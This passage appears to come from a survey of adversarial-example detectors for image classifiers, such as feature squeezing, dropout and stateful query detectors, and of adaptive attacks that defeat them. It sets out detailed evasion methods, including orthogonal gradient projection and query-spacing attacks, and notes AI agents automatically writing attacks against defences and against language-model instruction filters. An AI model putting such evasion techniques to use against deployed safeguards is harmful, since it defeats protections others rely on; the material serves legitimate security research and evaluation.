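Chen and colleagues came closer to the right experiment, though they tested rounding alone, without a detector. Their attack used the smooth approximation of rounding and stayed within the 0.3 limit from the start, for 100 steps. On MNIST, rounding to two levels still substantially improved accuracy under attack, both for an ordinary network and one with adversarial training. They also proved that, for some digits, no perturbation within the limit would change the label. This is possible because a perturbation of 0.3 cannot alter the rounded value of most pixels, so the attacker controls only the few grey ones.

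This result supports the MNIST detector better than the clipping experiment does. At a threshold of 0.0029, an attack that passes the detector must also fool the classifier on the rounded copy, apart from near-ties. If no change of up to 0.3 can fool the classifier on the rounded copy of a given digit, no attack within that limit can evade the detector on that digit. Xu and colleagues were therefore probably right that their MNIST detector resists changes of this size fairly well. How well is unknown, because nobody appears to have optimised an attack against the full detector within the limit.

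On colour images, Chen and colleagues found that rounding gave no substantial improvement for ordinary networks. They limited the change to 2 steps out of 255 on CIFAR-10, 1 step on ImageNet and 8 steps on a set of photographs of German traffic signs. Results on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST, were also worse than on MNIST.

### Random cutoffs

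The random cutoff is meant to keep an attacker from preparing for the squeezer by hiding its exact settings. Xu and colleagues suggested going further, with a different random cutoff for each pixel or randomly chosen regions for the median filter. In their experiment, the random cutoff reduced the success rate of the untargeted, unclipped attack from 68% to 17%. They did not report its effect on the false positive rate, which matters because a moving cutoff also changes the grey edges of legitimate digits, and the threshold allows very little change.

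The attacker then recovered most of the lost success rate by optimising against cutoffs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 together. This made the changes to the images larger, with the average L2 rising from 2.80 to 3.63 in the untargeted case, and Xu and colleagues noted that many of the resulting images were unrecognisable.

When the target was the least likely class, this stronger attack beat the random detector 29% of the time, while the simpler attack beat the fixed one 24% of the time. The difference may be due to chance, since the test used only 100 digits. But adding randomness should not make a detector easier to beat, so the result fits the earlier suspicion that the attack on the fixed detector was far from the best available.

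Three cutoffs are also a poor substitute for the full range. Athalye and colleagues examined a defence that randomly resized and padded images. Its designers had attacked a small set of fixed patterns and reported that accuracy fell no lower than 32.8%. Athalye and colleagues concluded that this attack had overfitted to those patterns. When they averaged over the whole distribution, accuracy fell to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it worked in all ten trials. The same method should work on a random cutoff, although neither group tried it.

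An attacker can get around this kind of randomness even more simply by using only pure black and pure white pixels. These round to themselves whatever the cutoff, so the image gets the same rounding score of zero from the random squeezer as from the fixed one. More generally, the attacker needs to keep pixels out of the range where the cutoff is likely to fall, roughly 0.35 to 0.65. This requires larger changes and would often be impossible under a limit of 0.3, so the random cutoff makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out.

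If the defender draws a new cutoff for every submission, an attacker may be able to resubmit a rejected image. The per-attempt success rate then understates the attacker's overall chance of success, unless the system counts alarms and blocks whoever causes them.

### Later attacks on all three squeezers

The work published in 2017 and 2018 left open whether the detectors for colour images could withstand an adaptive attack. The CIFAR-10 detector that He and colleagues attacked lacked non-local means, which Xu and colleagues added later. They ran the adaptive attack only on MNIST, because they had no version of non-local means that would work with the attack code. The detectors with published detection rates of 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had therefore not been tested against an adaptive attack.

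In most other respects, the CIFAR-10 detector that He and colleagues defeated was stricter than the final version. It rounded to 3 bits instead of 5, and it also compared the two squeezed copies with each other. The attacks averaged a score of 0.168, far below the final version's threshold of 1.1402. Apart from its different classifier, only non-local means could make the final version harder to evade. In the static tests, adding both rounding and non-local means to the median filter raised the detection rate by less than one percentage point.

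Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, tested the version with all three squeezers as a baseline for a detector of their own. Their attack minimised the usual classification error for a chosen wrong label plus the sum of the three squeezers' scores. It used the gradient approximation of Athalye and colleagues for rounding and non-local means. No colour value could change by more than 0.1, and the attack respected this limit throughout instead of clipping at the end. They used 1,000 images from each dataset and set the threshold for a false positive rate of 10%, which is more generous to the detector than the usual 5%. The detection rates were:

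| Classifier | PGD loss | Carlini-Wagner loss |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 6.2% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 0.8% | 2.1% |

The same detector had caught 73.7% of adversarial images on ImageNet and 89.2% on CIFAR-10 when the attackers did not know about it. In every row of the table, the detector flagged adversarial images less often than legitimate ones. A higher threshold, set for 5% false positives, would catch no more of the adversarial images.

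Yu and colleagues did not state the squeezers' exact settings, and their classifiers differ from the original ones. They also did not report separately how often this attack fooled the classifier, although with changes of up to 0.1 it probably did not often fail. These reservations are small compared with the size of the effect. A weak baseline is also normally a concern when researchers test a rival method, but a different bit depth or filter strength seems unlikely to raise detection from 1% to a useful level.

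The size of the change is a more serious limitation. A limit of 0.1 is about 25 of the 255 steps in an image file, and Yu and colleagues said that it often produces visible distortion. At this size, the attacker does not always need to know about the detector. On ImageNet, a static attack with the Carlini-Wagner loss reduced the detection rate to 2.0%. With the PGD loss, however, knowledge of the detector lowered the rate from 67.2% to 0.2%.

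At a limit of 0.03, which is closer to what most papers on colour images allow, Yu and colleagues tested feature squeezing only against static attacks. It caught 75.8% of those using the PGD loss and 33.6% of those using the Carlini-Wagner loss. No published test seems to have optimised an attack on all three squeezers within that smaller limit. The best available evidence is He and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, in which two squeezers failed every time at an average change of about 3 steps per colour value. Adding the third squeezer, non-local means, would be unlikely to reverse that result.

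A later attack needed no gradients, so the flat slope of rounding was no obstacle. Baia, Di Bari and Poggioni (2021), in *Effective Universal Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks using a MOE Approach*, altered CIFAR-10 images with five Instagram-style photo filters that adjust contrast, saturation and brightness. An evolutionary algorithm chose the order and strength of the filters using only the results of submitting images. It favoured combinations that changed many labels and triggered few alarms from a detector with all three squeezers.

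The algorithm tuned a single combination on 200 images, and Baia and colleagues then applied it unchanged to 9,800 others. The best versions changed the label on about 64% of these, and the detector flagged only about 3.5% of the successful ones, so roughly 61% of the 9,800 got a changed label and passed the detector. The result is hard to compare directly with the original 84.53% because the classifier was a small and fairly old network, and the paper gives the threshold ambiguously and without a false positive rate.

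The changes also differ in having no limit in any norm. A person would notice the edit but not recognise it as an attack. The squeezers remove fine detail, and a filter that warms the colours of a whole photograph adds hardly any, so the photograph is still too warm after squeezing. The classifier makes the same mistake on both versions, and the score stays low.

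## Studies that attacked many detectors

Feature squeezing uses simple filters with no trained parts, so more sophisticated detectors might hold up better against adaptive attacks. Several studies have tested many detectors with the same procedure, which gives a better idea of how common vulnerability to these attacks is.

Carlini and Wagner took the first seven papers that proposed detectors and tested all ten methods in them:

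- Three train a network to recognise adversarial examples. Grosse and co-workers give the classifier an extra "adversarial" class, Gong and co-workers train a separate network on the images, and Metzen and co-workers train one on the activity in the classifier's inner layers.
- Three use principal component analysis (PCA), which redescribes an image in terms of directions, starting with the one along which the data vary most.
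- Two compare statistical distributions, either of whole sets of images or of the activity in the last hidden layer.
- Two check whether the prediction survives a disturbance, which is either a blur or the random switching-off of parts of the network. These are the closest relatives of feature squeezing.

Carlini and Wagner tested the detectors with the targeted Carlini-Wagner L2 attack on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or both. They ran a static attack, then an adaptive one and, if those two had not settled the outcome, a limited-knowledge attack. For the adaptive attacks, they compared the average L2 change with the change needed to fool an undefended classifier.

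### What a stronger static attack revealed

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had reported, even against an attack that was not designed to evade them. Metzen's detector caught 99% of examples from FGSM and JSMA, but the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of those from the Carlini-Wagner attack and wrongly flagged 28% of legitimate images. A detector that applied PCA to the inner layers in several stages, and flagged an image if any stage classified it as adversarial, had false positive rates of 92% on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10. The test on whole sets of images failed to distinguish 10,000 adversarial CIFAR-10 images from legitimate ones.

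The remaining detectors looked good until the attacks became adaptive. The table gives representative results.

| Detector | Dataset | Static attack | L2 change, undefended → defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class (Grosse) | MNIST | 98.5% caught | 2.05 → 2.26 |
| Separate network (Gong) | MNIST | 98% caught | 2.05 → 2.31 |
| Network on inner layers (Metzen) | CIFAR-10 | 81% caught | 0.169 → 0.227 |
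| Density in last hidden layer | MNIST | caught, no rate given | 2.05 → 3.81 |
| Random switching-off (dropout) | MNIST | 75% caught | 2.05 → 3.68 |
| Random switching-off (dropout) | CIFAR-10 | 95% caught | about 0.2 → 1.1 |
| 3 by 3 blur | MNIST | 80% no longer fooled the classifier | no increase |

A detector that catches most static attacks can still fail against an adaptive one. Grosse's detector caught 98.5% of static attacks, and the network labelled half of the rest correctly, but the adaptive attack succeeded on every image with changes 10% larger. Keeping the trained detector secret hardly helped. An attacker who trained a stand-in on separate data succeeded 98% of the time with an average change of 5.3, compared with 5.1 for the same kind of attack on an undefended network at the same success rate.

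The blur result bears most directly on feature squeezing. A static attacker had to triple the change to the image to ensure that the wrong label survived blurring. But averaging each 3 by 3 window is equivalent to a convolutional layer with fixed weights, so an attacker can treat the blur as the first layer of the network and attack the combined network. Against this attack, the blur gave no protection. He et al. found much the same for the median filter.

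### Making one network out of two

Grosse's network already has an "adversarial" class, so an attacker can simply aim for one of the other classes. Gong's and Metzen's detectors are separate from the classifier. To attack them, Carlini and Wagner built a combined function G that behaves like a classifier with one more class. For N ordinary classes with logits Z(x)ᵢ, and a detector whose output D(x) is positive when it flags the image,

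G(x)ᵢ = Z(x)ᵢ for the ordinary classes,

G(x)ₙ₊₁ = (D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z(x)ⱼ for the "adversarial" class.

Suppose the classifier's logits are 5, 3 and 0. If D(x) is 0.4, the extra class gets a logit of 1.4 × 5 = 7, so G returns the extra class. If D(x) is −0.4, the extra class gets 0.6 × 5 = 3, so G returns the class with a logit of 5, as the classifier does. This works as long as the classifier's highest logit is positive. An image therefore fools the classifier and passes the detector if G returns a wrong class other than the extra one. The attacker can run the standard Carlini-Wagner attack on G with no other change.

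Other functions would meet the same logical requirement, but Carlini and Wagner chose this one because it is mostly linear in the outputs of the two networks. If the loss varied by several orders of magnitude during the search, no single value of the attack's balancing constant c would work throughout, and the search would fail even where adversarial examples exist.

### The dropout detector and the choice of loss

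One detector uses dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. It runs the network 30 times on the same image, adds up the variances of the class probabilities, and flags the image if the sum, U(x), exceeds a threshold τ. On MNIST it detected 96% of FGSM and JSMA examples while flagging fewer than 1% of legitimate digits.

Carlini and Wagner first replaced D(x) in the combined function with U(x) − τ. The detector still caught 60% of the resulting images. A designer who stopped there could have honestly reported that the detector withstood most adaptive attacks.

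The attack had failed because U depends on probabilities, which barely move while a network is confident, and not on logits. Carlini and Wagner gave up on U altogether. They drew K fixed copies of the network, each with different parts switched off, and added up the ordinary attack loss for all of them:

ℓ′(x′) = ℓ₁(x′) + ℓ₂(x′) + … + ℓ_K(x′)

Each term falls as the target's logit rises in one copy. If all K copies give the target label, other random copies probably will too, so the predictions agree and U is small. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. An attacker could attack feature squeezing in the same way, by searching for an image that gets the same confident wrong label before squeezing and in every squeezed copy, without computing the detector's score.

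Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only detector of the ten that they had not completely broken. On CIFAR-10 it made the attacker change the image about five times as much. The average change rose to 1.1, which, if spread evenly, shifts each colour value by about 5 steps out of 255. They still found this imperceptible. They attributed the increase to dropout's randomness, which forces the attacker to find examples that work on unseen networks, and such examples need larger changes anyway.

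### The border pixels of MNIST

One of the PCA detectors seemed to rely on a real difference between adversarial and legitimate images. Hendrycks and Gimpel observed that adversarial examples have unusually large weights on the last principal components, the directions along which legitimate images vary least. Carlini and Wagner reproduced this result on MNIST and then looked for its cause.

MNIST digits are centred, so the pixels along the border are almost always exactly 0. The last 74 of the 784 principal components lie almost entirely in those pixels and account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training data. An attack that isn't designed to avoid the border will raise some border pixels slightly above 0, which produces unusually large values in the last components. The detector therefore depended on how the makers of MNIST had framed the digits. Carlini and Wagner found no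 detectable difference between adversarial and clean images on CIFAR-10, where the border contains ordinary parts of the picture.

Even on MNIST, an attacker can leave the border unchanged. Carlini and Wagner's more general attack confined the whole change to the first components, which defeats this detector by construction.

Carlini and Wagner also tested a defence that keeps only the first K principal components of an image before classifying it. They trained 26 versions, and the best, with 25 components, took nearly three times as much distortion to fool as a version that kept all 784. However, these were simple fully connected networks, and an ordinary undefended convolutional network was both more accurate and harder to fool than the best of them. When they put the same reduction in front of a convolutional network, the benefit disappeared.

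The density detector also worked on MNIST and failed on CIFAR-10, where 80% of adversarial images looked more typical of their class than the originals. The 1-bit squeezer's success similarly depends on MNIST.

### Combining unrelated detectors

He and colleagues, whose attack on feature squeezing appears above, also attacked a combination of Gong's, Metzen's and the density detector on CIFAR-10. The combination flagged an image if any of the three detectors did, so it might catch images that a single detector would miss. They set D(x) to the largest of the three detectors' outputs and used the same function G. The average L2 change rose from 0.11 for the undefended network to 0.18, an increase of about 60%, but it was still invisible.

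They also made adversarial examples against each detector alone and tried them on the other two:

| Attack made against | Fools Gong's | Fools Metzen's | Fools density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong's | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen's | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Density | 21% | 18% | 100% |

He and colleagues attributed the small benefit of combining detectors to this transfer. The table only partly supports that explanation. The density detector, which does badly on CIFAR-10, let through more than 90% of the examples made against the others, so it added almost nothing to the combination. Although Gong's and Metzen's detectors are both networks trained on adversarial examples, only about half of the attacks on one also fooled the other. Where attacks did not transfer, the attack on the combination had to optimise against all three detectors together, and the small rise in distortion suggests that this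 was easy.

A purpose-built combination did somewhat better. Abbasi and Gagné trained classifiers that each specialise in some of the digits, plus one general classifier, and treated disagreement among them as a sign of attack. An attack by He and colleagues made all the relevant classifiers agree on a wrong label of the attackers' choice for every image tested. It changed the images by 2.50 on average, 81% more than was needed to fool a single classifier.

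### Defences whose designers had tried adaptive attacks

Defences continued to fail even after designers began testing them against attackers who knew how they worked. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimated that the share of new defences tested against such adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They examined thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences and got past all of them. Eight aimed to classify adversarial examples correctly, and the other five were detectors or included a detection step.

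**Stability under noise.** A detector by Roth and co-workers adds random noise to an image and flags the image if the logits shift too much towards another class. This is close to feature squeezing, with noise in place of a squeezer. The designers reported detecting 71.4% of attacks that changed each pixel by up to 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues showed that the score is the sum of two parts, one large if the prediction is fragile and the other large if the original prediction is unusually confident. Attacks that make the smallest possible change produce fragile examples, while attacks that push as far as they can within a limit produce overconfident ones. The detector catches both because legitimate images are neither fragile nor overconfident.

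The new attack picked a legitimate image xₜ from another class and copied its logits, by minimising

‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖₂²

With the classifier's confidence in the altered images now at a natural level, the detector caught only 17% of them with one source of noise and 10% with ten. When the attack also averaged over the noise at each step, detection fell to 0% and the classifier was wrong every time.

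Yu and colleagues built a detector that outperformed feature squeezing in their own comparison. It applies two opposing tests. The prediction must stay the same when noise is added, but a few gradient steps must be enough to change it, which rules out overconfident images. Yu and colleagues had attacked the detector with a sum of four losses. Tramèr and colleagues used a much simpler attack. They made a very confident adversarial example, then searched along the straight line between it and the original image for a point that passed both tests. Accuracy fell to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector detected none of the attacks.

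They had suspected a problem because, at the same limit, attacks in the designers' tests succeeded 8.5% of the time with one standard loss and 32% with another, and such losses normally give similar results. The cause was the designers' own version of the PGD attack, which left out the step that takes the sign of the gradient.

**Unusual class probabilities.** A complicated classifier that models how images arise also rejected inputs with unusual class probabilities. This check detected only 20% of attacks on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10 when the attack targeted the classifier alone. Copying the internal features of a legitimate image raised the success rate to 100% on CIFAR-10. On MNIST each attack worked about 90% of the time, because the model's randomness makes it mislabel 5% to 10% of clean digits.

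One detector for speech recognition transcribes the first part of a recording and compares the result with the start of the full transcript. The designers' adaptive attack sometimes failed even with no limit on the distortion, which suggests a fault in the attack. An attack by Tramèr and colleagues succeeded every time. The largest change it made to the signal had a median of 46 on a scale of 65,536 values, compared with 41 without the detector.

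**One detector per class.** The fifth system came closest to withstanding the attacks. It trains a separate detector for each class on adversarial examples, and Tramèr and colleagues initially expected it to be robust. Its designers had tested it with an attack whose loss rewarded a higher score from *any* wrong class's detector, although only the predicted class's detector can reject the image. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted one class at a time, which cut robust accuracy from 30% to 11% for one version and from 55% to 37% for the other, at a false positive rate of 5%. More steps and restarts lowered accuracy by only about one more percentage point. The second version therefore has some robustness, but less than ordinary adversarial training gives without a detector.

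### When two losses work against each other

Several of these failures came from adding losses together. An attacker who wants to fool a classifier and a detector naturally minimises

L(x′) + λ · g(x′)

where L measures how far the image is from the wrong label, g is the detector's score relative to its threshold, and λ sets the balance. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, explained why this can stall. In an invented example with λ = 1, the right class still leads by 2 and the detector's score is already 1 below its threshold. A step that widens the right class's lead to 3 and lowers the detector's score by another 3 reduces the sum by 2. The search takes the step, although the detector was already satisfied and the image is now further from fooling the classifier. Bryniarski and colleagues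 call this perturbation waste, because it uses up the allowed change on a condition that the image already meets. Adjusting λ may help, but the value that suits the start of a search may not suit the end.

Their first remedy uses one gradient at each step instead of adding the losses. The step follows the detector's gradient if the image already has the target label, and the classifier's gradient otherwise. But the two gradients may point in nearly opposite directions, so that each step undoes the one before.

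The second remedy removes the conflicting part of each step. A step for the classifier uses only the part of its gradient at right angles to the detector's gradient:

∇L − (∇L · ∇g / ‖∇g‖²) ∇g

Suppose an image has two pixels, the classifier's loss falls fastest in the direction (3, 4), and the detector's score falls fastest in the direction (−1, 0). A step along (3, 4) would brighten the first pixel, which raises the detector's score. Removing that component leaves (0, 4). A small enough step in this direction still lowers the classifier's loss and leaves the detector's score almost unchanged. Steps to lower the detector's score are likewise computed by removing the component along the classifier's direction.

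Bryniarski and colleagues used these methods on four detectors that nobody had broken. The first plants hidden patterns in the classifier as bait and looks for their traces. The second trains a network on the classifier's internal activity. The third compares the classifier with a second one that receives a transformed image, much as feature squeezing compares predictions. The fourth uses statistics from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in pictures. Each attack aimed for a random target label and succeeded if the classifier assigned that label and the detector did not flag the image.

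| Detector | Original tests | New attack, limit 0.01 | New attack, limit 0.031 | Same, with 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted patterns | 2% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Inner activity | at most 13% | 83% | 100% | 87% |
| Transformed image | at most 9% | 93% | 100% | 98% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | 99% | 100% | 62% |

The first three columns of figures use a false positive rate of about 5%. At the larger limit, all four systems had 0% accuracy and detected 0% of the attacks. The last column uses a threshold that rejects half of all legitimate images, and most attacks still got through.

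Neither method was always better. At the smaller limit, the right-angle version succeeded 37% of the time against the detector of inner activity, and the simpler one succeeded 83% of the time. The steganalysis result is a little less secure than the others because Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt that detector with a simpler classifier and the simpler of its two sets of statistics. For the other three detectors, they worked from the designers' own code or models.

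Feature squeezing did not require any of this, since Yu and colleagues defeated it by simply adding its scores to the classification loss.

### Recurring faults and the advice that followed

The faults in these evaluations are mostly ordinary ones:

- *The attack stops too early.* The designers of one group of classifiers ran their attacks for 10 steps and reported 48% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size and ran 250 steps, and accuracy fell to 10%. Restarts and a different kind of attack took it to 0%.
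- *The loss does not track success.* An attack can then reach the best possible value of its loss and still fail, as with the detectors trained per class.
- *The attack comes from an earlier paper.* Designers often reused an attack that had defeated some other defence, without asking whether it suited their own.
- *The attack mishandles randomness.* In one case the designers averaged several finished attacks that had each failed. Averaging the gradients at every step worked much better.

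Carlini and Wagner had already advised designers to use strong iterative attacks, to show that their detector withstands an attacker who knows about it, and to test on more than MNIST. They also asked designers to report the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate and to publish their code, which the designers of seven of the ten detectors they studied had not done. Tramèr and colleagues added that an attack should be as simple as possible, because it is easier to find out why a simple attack failed. They recommended attacking the whole defence as one function where possible, finding the component that matters most, and trying several ways of minimising the loss. They also recommended putting static tests in an appendix.

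They also listed warning signs, such as an adaptive attack that does little better than a static one or an attack that fails even with no limit on distortion.

By these standards, Xu and colleagues evaluated feature squeezing better than most studies of the time evaluated their defences, but they tested their adaptive attack only on MNIST, and it often failed even with no limit on how much it could change the image.

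Passing a checklist of attacks doesn't prove that a detector is robust. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that for any given attack, someone can build a non-robust defence that stops it. A detector that survives all the published attacks may have been fitted to them.

### Which defences get attacked

Attackers choose which detectors to target, and a paper reporting a failed attack would be hard to publish. We would therefore expect every published attack to be successful even if some detectors were sound.

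This objection applies less to the two largest studies than it might seem. Carlini and Wagner chose the earliest papers, not the ones that looked weakest. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that had been accepted at a leading conference and used a distinct idea, and they state that they reported on every defence they initially selected. Together, the two studies covered fifteen detectors or systems with a detection step, and all fifteen did much worse under the new attacks or had already failed against static ones. Even if the fifteen were a random sample, as many as 18% of detectors could still be sound (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). The sample was not random, and all fifteen date from 2020 or earlier. Bryniarski and colleagues chose four unbroken detectors from well-regarded venues but did not say whether they had tried others.

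Publication habits also hide successful attacks. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *AutoAdvExBench* that researchers seldom regard breaking a single defence as a contribution, which is why the published attacks cover eight, nine, ten or thirteen defences at a time. They count over thirty peer-reviewed defences later shown to be ineffective. Their literature search found 1,652 papers that might propose a defence, so nobody has published a serious attack on most of them, but this is not evidence that they are robust.

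Nicholas Carlini is an author of every multi-defence study described in this section, which is another reason for some caution. However, the designers of the defences checked many of the results. Twelve of the thirteen teams that Tramèr and colleagues contacted confirmed the attacks on their defences, and the designers of two of Bryniarski and colleagues' four detectors confirmed that the adversarial images worked. If a sound detector had gone unnoticed, later researchers would probably be using it, but *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) still describes the robustness of image models as largely unsolved.

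### Automated attacks

If defences were easy to break, researchers could attack every new detector, and much of this selection problem would go away. Tramèr and colleagues did not expect this. They wrote that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, by which they meant automated with fixed tools. The best such tool at the time, AutoAttack, only partly succeeded on two of the four defences tested both with it and in their study, and it could not handle detectors.

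AI agents can read a defence's code and write a new attack for it. Carlini and colleagues built a benchmark of 51 working implementations of defences from 46 papers, plus 24 cleaner versions written as exercises for students. An agent gets the code and 1,000 images, and may change each pixel by up to 8/255, or 0.3 on MNIST. It succeeds if it cuts accuracy to below half the normal level.

The best agent on the published code, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 defences, or about 21%. On the exercises, Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of 24, or 75%. Its score on the published code appears as 13% in one place and 17% in another. The cost was about $0.50 to $4 per defence.

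Most of the failures had little to do with the strength of the defences. The best agent got 31 of the 51 implementations to run in a usable form, obtained gradients from 22, and made a single-step attack work on 13. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library. When an agent could run a defence but not get gradients, the obstacle was usually a component with no useful slope. Rounding creates the same difficulty in feature squeezing. Feature squeezing is among the 46 papers, but the results are listed by code repository and its name does not appear among them.

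Five of six agent set-ups reduced accuracy behind MagNet, the detector with trained filters, from 71% to below 1%. All six did almost as well against a newer detector called BAARD. But the best attempt against Yu and colleagues' detector only lowered accuracy from 49% to 36%, and no agent made any progress against the planted patterns, although people had already reduced accuracy to 0% on both of these defences. Giving the agents the published attack paper did not help much.

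These agents ran on models from 2024 and early 2025. Models have become far better at long programming tasks since then, so an agent could probably do much better than 21% now. There is similar evidence from language models, where AI agents in *Claudini* (2026) devised attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, and the gains carried over to other models and tasks. Automated testing doesn't always make such a difference. In *AutoDojo* (2026), adaptive attacks on filters against malicious instructions often had only modestly higher success rates than static ones, such as 14.8% instead of 6.6% for one filter.

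## Detectors tested by their designers against informed attackers

Most of the detectors described so far faced no serious adaptive attack until after publication. Some designers now plan for such attacks from the start, either by training the detector on them or by choosing evidence that an attacker should find hard to fake.

### Training a detector on attacks against itself

In *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) present RADAR, a method that leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a second network to label images "benign" or "adversarial". This detector first trains on clean images and static PGD examples. In a second stage, the right-angle attack of Bryniarski and colleagues alters each batch of images to fool both the classifier and the current detector. The detector then trains on equal numbers of clean and altered images, and the attack on the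 next batch targets the updated detector.

Lapid and colleagues tested six network designs on CIFAR-10, SVHN and 50 classes of ImageNet, allowing changes of up to 16/255 per colour value. After the first stage, the detectors separated static PGD examples from clean images perfectly (ROC-AUC 1.00), but adaptive attacks beat them 84% to 99% of the time on average, depending on the dataset, at a false positive rate of 5%. After the second stage, the attacks' average success rate was between 0% and 2%, and the highest single result was 6%.

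Lapid and colleagues' own results suggest that the attack missed some adversarial examples. When they lowered the limit on the change below 16/255, attacks generally succeeded *more* often, up to 17% of the time on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Any image that satisfies a smaller limit also satisfies the 16/255 limit, so the true success rate at 16/255 must be at least as high as at any smaller limit. They used a step size of 0.03, about half the 16/255 limit (0.063), so the search may have skipped the subtle changes that worked best.

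The other sign is the attacker's loss. Before the second stage it fell to zero within a few steps, and afterwards it levelled off early at values orders of magnitude higher. Lapid and colleagues took this as evidence of resilience, but the loss also levels off this way when the gradients don't help the attacker's search. Testing smaller steps, a different loss or another norm might have shown which explanation was right. They tested only PGD and the two methods of Bryniarski and colleagues, one of which had supplied the training examples. It isn't clear whether anyone outside the group has attacked RADAR.

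### A second network that checks the first

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, use the same basic idea but get much more modest results. Their "verifier" starts as a copy of the classifier and learns to give the correct label even when an attack has fooled the original. The detector's score is

A(x) = 1 − (the verifier's probability for the class that the classifier chose)

If the classifier predicts "truck" and the verifier gives "truck" a probability of 0.3, the score is 0.7. Each predicted class has its own threshold, and about 5% of clean images score above it. Like feature squeezing, the method compares two predictions, but the second comes from a different network instead of from running the classifier on a squeezed image.

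For each training image with correct label y, an attack looks for a nearby image u that minimises

(classifier's error on a wrong label r) − (verifier's error on y) + 0.05 · G(u, r)

The first term makes the classifier predict r, and the second pushes the verifier away from the correct label. For each class, Vashagh and Razavi-Far pick up to 256 internal activations that best separate real members of the class from adversarial examples aimed at it. G, the "signature" term, is small when u's activations resemble those of real members of class r. They then train the verifier to label images made this way correctly while still behaving like the classifier on clean ones.

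The table gives the share of successful targeted examples that each detector accepted. The last column covers four simpler detectors, each tested against a PGD attack that targets its own score.

| Dataset | Verifier, PGD, L-infinity limit 8/255 | Verifier, Carlini-Wagner style, L2 limit 3.0 | Four other detectors, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57% | 96% | 98–100% |
| SVHN | 57% | 95% | 97–99% |
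| STL-10 | 51% | 38% | almost 100% |

Two other L-infinity attacks, not used to train the verifier, gave almost the same results as PGD. The L2 attack did far better on the first two datasets and worse on STL-10. Vashagh and Razavi-Far describe this as a limit on robustness across types of change, but the size of the changes allowed may partly explain it. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 distortion of 1.74, so an L2 limit of 3.0 allows a much larger change than the verifier was trained on. An STL-10 image at its usual 96 by 96 pixels has 27,648 values, and the same calculation gives 5.2, so the L2 limit is stricter than the L-infinity limit on that dataset.

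Adaptive training accounts for nearly all of the benefit. Without it, ROC-AUC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.82 to 0.01 and the attacker got through 99.8% of the time. The signatures named in the paper's title made detection slightly worse. Removing the signature term lowered the share of PGD examples that got through on CIFAR-10 from 57% to 51%. The signatures made the verifier more accurate on clean images, but this matters less because the system takes its labels from the classifier.

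An attacker who beats a detector about half the time when the target label is fixed in advance would presumably succeed more often if free to choose any of the nine wrong labels. Still, these results are easier to believe than RADAR's, because the attacks often work, even at half the distortion limit at which RADAR's attackers almost always failed. The paper is only weeks old, so outsiders have had little time to test it.

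### Watching for a series of similar queries

Stateful detectors record past inputs and look for runs of similar ones. This can help against attackers who lack the classifier's weights and have to learn by submitting images and reading the outputs. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, report that two standard attacks of this kind need roughly 20,000 to 35,000 queries per adversarial image. An attacker with a good stand-in classifier may need only one query, which leaves no series to detect.

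Blacklight, a stateful detector from 2022, rounds pixel values much as the bit-depth squeezer does. It then cuts the image into windows and stores short fingerprints of some of the windows. Nearly identical images share many fingerprints, so Blacklight flags an image that shares too many with an earlier one.

Feng (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, defeated detectors of this type with an attack called OARS. OARS first uses the detector's rejections to find how different two queries must be to pass as unrelated. It then runs an ordinary attack with queries that are at least that different. Success rates rose from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets.

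Others have since evaded Blacklight in simpler ways. Lee and colleagues change one randomly chosen pixel in every window by a full rounding step, so the fingerprints no longer match even though the images still look alike. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) adds randomness to its queries, and Blacklight detected none of its attacks on ImageNet.

The detector that Lee and colleagues built in response works in two phases:

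1. It rounds each image with a secret random offset and some random rounding up, then groups images that share many windows.
2. Once a group has at least 15 images, it takes the class predicted for the first one and follows that class's probability through the group. A standard statistical test (Ljung-Box) checks whether successive values are correlated.

The second phase is meant to prevent false alarms. Stills from a security camera look alike, but the small differences between them do not depend on the classifier's earlier answers. An attacker uses those answers to choose each query, so the probability tends to drift. In tests on 100 sequences of camera stills per dataset, Blacklight flagged all 100 on CIFAR-10 and 96 on ImageNet, while the new detector flagged none. Both detectors caught all 100 attack sequences on each dataset.

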